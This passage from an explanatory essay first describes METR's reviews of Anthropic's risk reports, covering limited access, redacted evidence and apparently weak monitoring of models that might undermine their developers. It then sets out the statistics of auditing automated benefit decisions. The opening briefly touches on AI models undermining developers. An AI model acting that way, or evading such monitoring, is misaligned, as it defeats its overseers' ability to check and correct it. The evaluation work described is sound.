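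Jurkovic and colleagues had much less access than an auditor would need. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the underlying records. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

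Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Company auditors work under a similar ban.

METR then used extensive private data to examine another part of the same risk report, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

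Readers cannot easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have read it differently. A company auditor's working papers are also confidential, but inspectors from the PCAOB or the FRC can demand to see them. Evaluators of AI developers have no similar established inspectorate, which is one reason Cotra wants them to publish their evidence.

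## What sampling can and cannot support for automated decisions

Checking whether somebody qualifies for a benefit is easier than checking whether an AI model might undermine its developers, because the rules for a benefit are public and a reviewer can contact the claimant and gather the facts. Suppose a national agency uses software to make 10 million decisions a year to grant, change, refuse or stop people's payments. The agency wants an auditor to sign a public statement about how many of these decisions are right. For each decision, a reviewer spends two hours interviewing the claimant and collecting fresh evidence, so the auditor can review a few thousand at most.

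### What a clean sample rules out

The auditor picks *n* decisions at random, and the reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. By the same arithmetic that gave a sample of 60 in the test of controls, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is close to:

**3 ÷ n**

Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

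| Reviews, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong decisions that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The total number of decisions barely affects these percentages, but it determines how many people they represent. At an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year, a 1% limit means there could be as many as 100 mistakes. With the 10 million decisions here, there could be as many as 100,000.

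Clean samples are also unlikely in practice. Published error rates for benefits are often several per cent of spending, and if 3% of this agency's decisions were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about once in 10,000 attempts. If the reviewers found three errors in 300, the best estimate would be 1%, but the upper limit would be about 2.6%, or 260,000 decisions. The limits in the table are the lowest that samples of those sizes can give.

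### Smaller groups and rarer harms

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the software misreads foreign payslips and gets all 50,000 decisions about people who work abroad wrong. These are 0.5% of all decisions, so the agency could truthfully report an error rate below 1%. A sample of 300 decisions would include none of them 22% of the time.

To establish a separate 1% limit for each of 50 groups, the auditor needs 300 clean reviews from each, or 15,000 in total. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to separate age and gender groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

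Even 15,000 reviews are too few if the auditor wants 95% confidence that all 50 limits hold at once. A group with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample by luck, so if all 50 groups had that rate, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them would produce a clean sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) addresses a similar problem in search systems by dividing the permitted risk equally among the limits. With 50 groups, each gets a risk of 0.1%, which requires 688 clean reviews per group, or about 34,400 in all. The auditor also has to choose the groups in advance and may overlook one, such as people who work abroad.

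Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples. Suppose one decision in a million leaves a seriously ill person unable to pay for treatment, which at this agency means ten people a year. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 3 million reviews that found no such case to rule out a rate that high. The exact figure is nearer 2.6 million, because the sample would include more than a quarter of all the decisions. Three million reviews would occupy about 3,000 people for a year. A sample of practical size therefore provides almost no evidence about harms this rare. The agency has to look for them by investigating complaints and deaths, and by testing the software on cases designed to make it fail.

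Some mistakes may be of a kind that nobody has seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can recalculate the limit after every case and stop once it is low enough, as in the sequential audits described earlier. Li and colleagues tested the method on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds, and needed about 3,000 cases on average to bring the limit below 10%. Benefit software probably fails in fewer ways than a coding agent, but an auditor who has reviewed a few hundred decisions should still expect new kinds of failure.

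### When reviewers miss errors

The limits so far assume that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they examine. If they catch only 70% of errors, 300 clean reviews show that *detectable* errors are below 1%. The limit on all errors is then:

**1% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4%**

This means up to about 143,000 decisions could be wrong, instead of 100,000. To bring the limit back to 1%, the auditor needs about 430 reviews that find no errors.

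Reviewers can also call a correct decision wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for both kinds of mistake when a language model grades other models' answers. Applied to the agency, their formula becomes:

**actual error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors, wrongly flag 2% of correct decisions, and flag 2.68% of the sample. The actual error rate is then (2.68 − 2) ÷ (70 − 2), or 1%. But if their false-alarm rate is 2.5%, the error rate is below 0.3%. Most of the flags are false alarms, as with the invoice exceptions, so a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by having a second expert check every flag.

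The auditor also needs to measure the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 errors that the auditor had planted among their cases, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 58%. At that rate, 300 clean reviews would give an upper limit of about 1.7% on the error rate. The experts who decide which test cases contain errors can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that such mistakes distort the measured accuracy of any automated judge calibrated against human answers.

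Automated reviewers can still save human effort if people recheck a random sample of their work. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, this cut human judgements from 3,045 to 896, although the testers had to run 8,943 cases instead of 3,045.

None of these corrections helps with a type of error that reviewers never notice. If reviewers learned the benefit rules from the same faulty manual as the programmers, they will approve the resulting wrong decisions however many they examine.

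### What counts as a correct decision

Some benefit rules, such as a limit on savings, give clear answers, but others require judgement, such as whether somebody is too disabled to work. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, pointed out that disability is a matter of degree, while the decision is yes or no. Mashaw thought most American disability cases that reached a hearing were so close that either answer could count as accurate. If competent reviewers would disagree about 5% of this agency's claims, a finding that fewer than 1% were wrong depends on who did the reviewing.

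The auditor could count as errors only decisions that no competent official would have made. This narrow definition makes reviews more consistent, but it also makes the agency look better, and the agency may prefer it for that reason.

For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Internal records suggested that this was because meeting the Board's target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a later article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an "appearance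 of accuracy". The Board chose the cases properly, and its random selection made the research possible, but proper sampling could not make up for a poor measure of error.

Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the system they are checking. Suppose an employer accidentally reports somebody's wages twice, and the software refuses the claim because the total is too high. A reviewer who reads only the agency's file will agree with the refusal. Interviewing the household, as reviewers of American food benefits do, could expose the mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a tool that would check case files before the state paid, and assumed that it could not detect income from an undisclosed job, which the file would not show.

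### Whether the system is still the same

A random sample from the whole year is enough for an opinion on last year's decisions, even if the software changed, but claimants and ministers also want to know whether they can rely on the system today.

Suppose the agency installs a new version two weeks before the year ends. The new version makes about 385,000 decisions, and a sample of 300 from the whole year will contain about 12 of them. Even if all 12 are correct, the auditor cannot rule out an error rate as high as 22% for the new version.

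Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits cannot establish a limit on the current error rate without some assumption about how that rate changes. The proof compares two situations with identical records up to today. The automated decisions whose outcomes are still unknown are all right in one situation and all wrong in the other, and the auditor cannot tell the two apart from the records.

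Deng proposes setting an allowance for change before looking at the results. If the agency assumes that the error rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points a month, and the reviewed decisions are six months old on average, the auditor adds 0.6 points to the limit. To show that the current rate is below 1%, the auditor must then show that the past rate was below 0.4%, which takes about 750 reviews that find no errors instead of 300. Under Deng's method, decisions go back to human staff when the evidence is too old or too thin to support automation. The allowance is still an assumption, and setting it too low could make an unsafe system look safe.

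A steady allowance is poorly suited to software whose supplier can replace the model overnight. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four language models in September 2025 to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed in name and university. A year later, three of the four were no longer available for the same test. The fourth, which kept its name, still favoured graduates of elite universities, but only about four-fifths as much as before. Facchini had not recorded which model answered under that name in 2025, so the cause of the change is uncertain. Every model in every round favoured elite graduates, which suggests that the direction of a bias may persist when models change, even if its size does not. The suppliers' notice periods for retiring or changing models ranged from nothing to six months.

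Facchini recommends that suppliers attach a version record to every response and that organisations repeat their audits when the model changes. The agency could require both in its contract, or run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. Establishing a separate 1% limit for each new version would take another 300 clean reviews. Some updates might need less work, and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies how auditors could allow for updates that preserve the property they measured.

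A sample can also make an update look better than it is. If reviewers found eight errors in total, six in 300 decisions before an update and two in 300 afterwards, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in seven even if the error rate had not changed. In simulations reported in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), audit methods that reached more correct conclusions sometimes also produced more false findings that an update had reduced unfairness.

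The decisions in the sample must also resemble the ones outside it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform could use a lenient model during an audit, then return to a stricter one. A benefits auditor can largely prevent this by sampling real decisions after the agency has issued them, using random numbers the agency could not have predicted. Invented claims are useful for testing unusual situations, but the software or the people running it might recognise them.

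### One claimant among 10 million decisions

Even if the audit meets all these conditions and shows that no more than 1% of the decisions are wrong, it is not obvious that this error rate is acceptable. Investors use the totals in accounts, so if one invoice is $200 too high and another is $200 too low, the errors cancel and the reported profit is right. If the agency wrongly refuses one family $200 and overpays another by $200, its total spending is also right, but the first family still has no money for food.

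Bone (1993), in *Statistical Adjudication*, examined a court's use of averages to decide individual claims. In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries*, a federal judge in Texas had 2,298 asbestos damages claims to resolve. The judge held jury trials for 160 of them, drawn at random from five disease groups, and gave everyone else the average award for their disease. An appeals court later overturned the plan. Bone thought the defendants had little to complain about, because the errors would largely cancel out over so many cases, and their total bill would probably be more accurate than if juries had heard every case. But a claimant with unusually severe injuries could expect less than a trial would have awarded, with no other cases to offset the loss.

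The benefits agency is in the same position as those defendants. It is involved in all 10 million decisions, so a low average error rate gives it most of the information it needs to manage its budget. But a claimant is involved in only one or two, and someone wrongly refused gains nothing when a stranger is overpaid.

Adding up the money also hides how much harm each error does. Mashaw put the average disability claim at about $30,000. Preventing a wrongful grant saves taxpayers that amount, but preventing a wrongful refusal only changes who holds the money. Society pays benefits because the money is worth more to a disabled person, and that extra value can't be measured in dollars. On this reasoning, refusing a severely disabled person is a much worse mistake than misjudging a borderline case, even if both claims are for the same amount.

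*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that even a very accurate rule may be wrong for a particular person, because accuracy describes how the rule performs on average. Decision-makers should therefore take care to exclude that possibility before they apply the rule, and take more care when the potential harm is greater. Software adds to the concern because an unchanged program will probably refuse the same person again for the same reason, whereas someone misjudged by one official may meet a different official next year.

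This cannot mean that the agency must never make a mistake. As Bone points out, a right to perfect accuracy would force a community to spend ruinous amounts on procedure. Human officials also make mistakes, and replacing the software with them might lead to more wrongful refusals. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of a wrongful decision, the likely value of extra safeguards and the government's interest. It held that the government could stop disability payments without first holding a hearing.

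The Texas judge in the asbestos case used a sample to decide what people would receive, while the auditor uses one to measure how well a system decides. A legislature can properly use the error rate to help choose between software and officials, or between two suppliers. But the rate does not justify a wrong refusal to the person refused, and the objection would apply in full to an agency that used it that way.

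### Directing the reviews at the worst mistakes

An auditor can take differences in harm into account when choosing the sample. Just as monetary unit sampling favours larger invoices, the sample can favour decisions that could cause more harm. Suppose 100,000 of the agency's decisions stop somebody's entire income, and the auditor can afford 3,000 reviews, all of which turn out clean:

| | 3,000 drawn from all decisions | 1,500 income stops and 1,500 others |
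|---|---|---|
| Reviews of income stops | about 30 | 1,500 |
| Wrongful income stops that could remain | about 9,500 | about 200 |
| Other wrong decisions that could remain | about 10,000 | about 20,000 |

The weighted sample gives a looser limit on minor decisions and a much tighter one on the most harmful ones. The auditor has to adjust each result for its chance of selection to estimate the error rate for all 10 million decisions. Statistics cannot determine how much worse one mistake is than another, so somebody has to choose the weights and defend them.

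The agency could have staff check all 100,000 income stops before they take effect. At two hours each, this would occupy about 100 people for a year, which a national agency can afford. But if 2% of these decisions were wrong and staff caught 70% of the errors, 600 people would still wrongly lose their income, compared with 2,000 without the checks.

Better tools might make such checks cheaper. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags for specific discrepancies. But the simulation assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flagged, and that each unaided check of part of a case had a 50% chance of success. Nobody had measured either figure for such a tool. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that AI might let agencies evaluate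 all their decisions continuously, though staff would then face the usual large number of false alarms.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to keep the total error rate approximately below a chosen limit by checking only some decisions. An agency could use it to control costs, but limiting the total error rate does not protect the people with most to lose. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, suggests combining random samples with targeted and peer review.

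Refusals need their own sample. If 2 million of the agency's decisions are refusals, a general sample of 300 will include about 60 of them, which is only enough to set an upper limit of 5% on the error rate among refusals, or 100,000 people. Drawing all 300 from the refusals lowers that limit to 1%, or 20,000 people.

One error in 300 reviews represents about 33,000 decisions, so the agency should look for other errors with the same cause. This is easier with software than with human officials, because programmers who find the faulty rule can often search the records for everyone it affected.

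Claimants still need a right of appeal, because reviewers can correct only the decisions they examine or trace. If 1% of the decisions are wrong for many unrelated reasons, reviewing 3,000 will correct about 30 errors and leave nearly 100,000 in place. An appeal is useful only if the agency explains its reasons well enough for the claimant to dispute them and the person who hears the appeal has the power to change the result.

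Appeals can also miss unfairness to a whole group. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) notes that people can demonstrate some injuries from AI only at the group level. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 8% of eligible rural applicants and 5% of eligible urban ones. Every wrongly refused applicant might win an appeal without anyone noticing that the software makes more mistakes against rural applicants, but a review of about 1,000 eligible applicants from each group would probably reveal the difference. Citron (2008) argued that careful quality control could partly replace the courtroom-style safeguards that automation makes ineffective. Quality control can do this for faults that affect many people, but someone with unusual circumstances still needs a hearing.

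### What an auditor could sign

A named auditor could truthfully sign a narrow statement about such a system. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 of the 2 million refusals, find 42 wrong, and have a second expert confirm each one. Their catch rate is 70%. The estimated error rate is 1.4% ÷ 0.7, or 2%, and the upper limit is about 2.6%. The auditor could write:

> Version 4.2 of the agency's software refused 2 million claims in 2026. We selected 3,000 of these refusals at random after the agency had issued them, interviewed the claimants and gathered our own evidence. We found that 42 were wrong under the published criteria. In a separate test, our reviewers detected 70% of errors. If they detected the same share here, about 40,000 refusals were wrong, and we are 95% confident that no more than 52,000 were. This conclusion covers refusals as a whole. It does not show that any particular refusal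 was right, that error rates were similar for all groups, or that rare and serious harms did not occur. It does not apply to any other version of the software.

This is more informative than a clean audit opinion. It also does not describe the software as accurate, fair or safe, because the sample could not support any of those claims without a definition and a limit.

The auditor does not judge whether 40,000 wrongful refusals are too many. A company's auditor can set materiality by considering what investors need. But claimants and taxpayers want different things from a benefits agency, and an auditor has no special authority to choose between them. If the agency wants a pass or a fail, the legislature should set the limits before the audit begins, with stricter limits for the decisions that do the most harm.

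By signing, the auditor takes responsibility for the sample, the evidence and the calculation, but the agency remains responsible for the 40,000 refusals. If the agency cannot show which version of the software made each decision, or will not let reviewers contact claimants, the auditor should explain why they cannot give an estimate.
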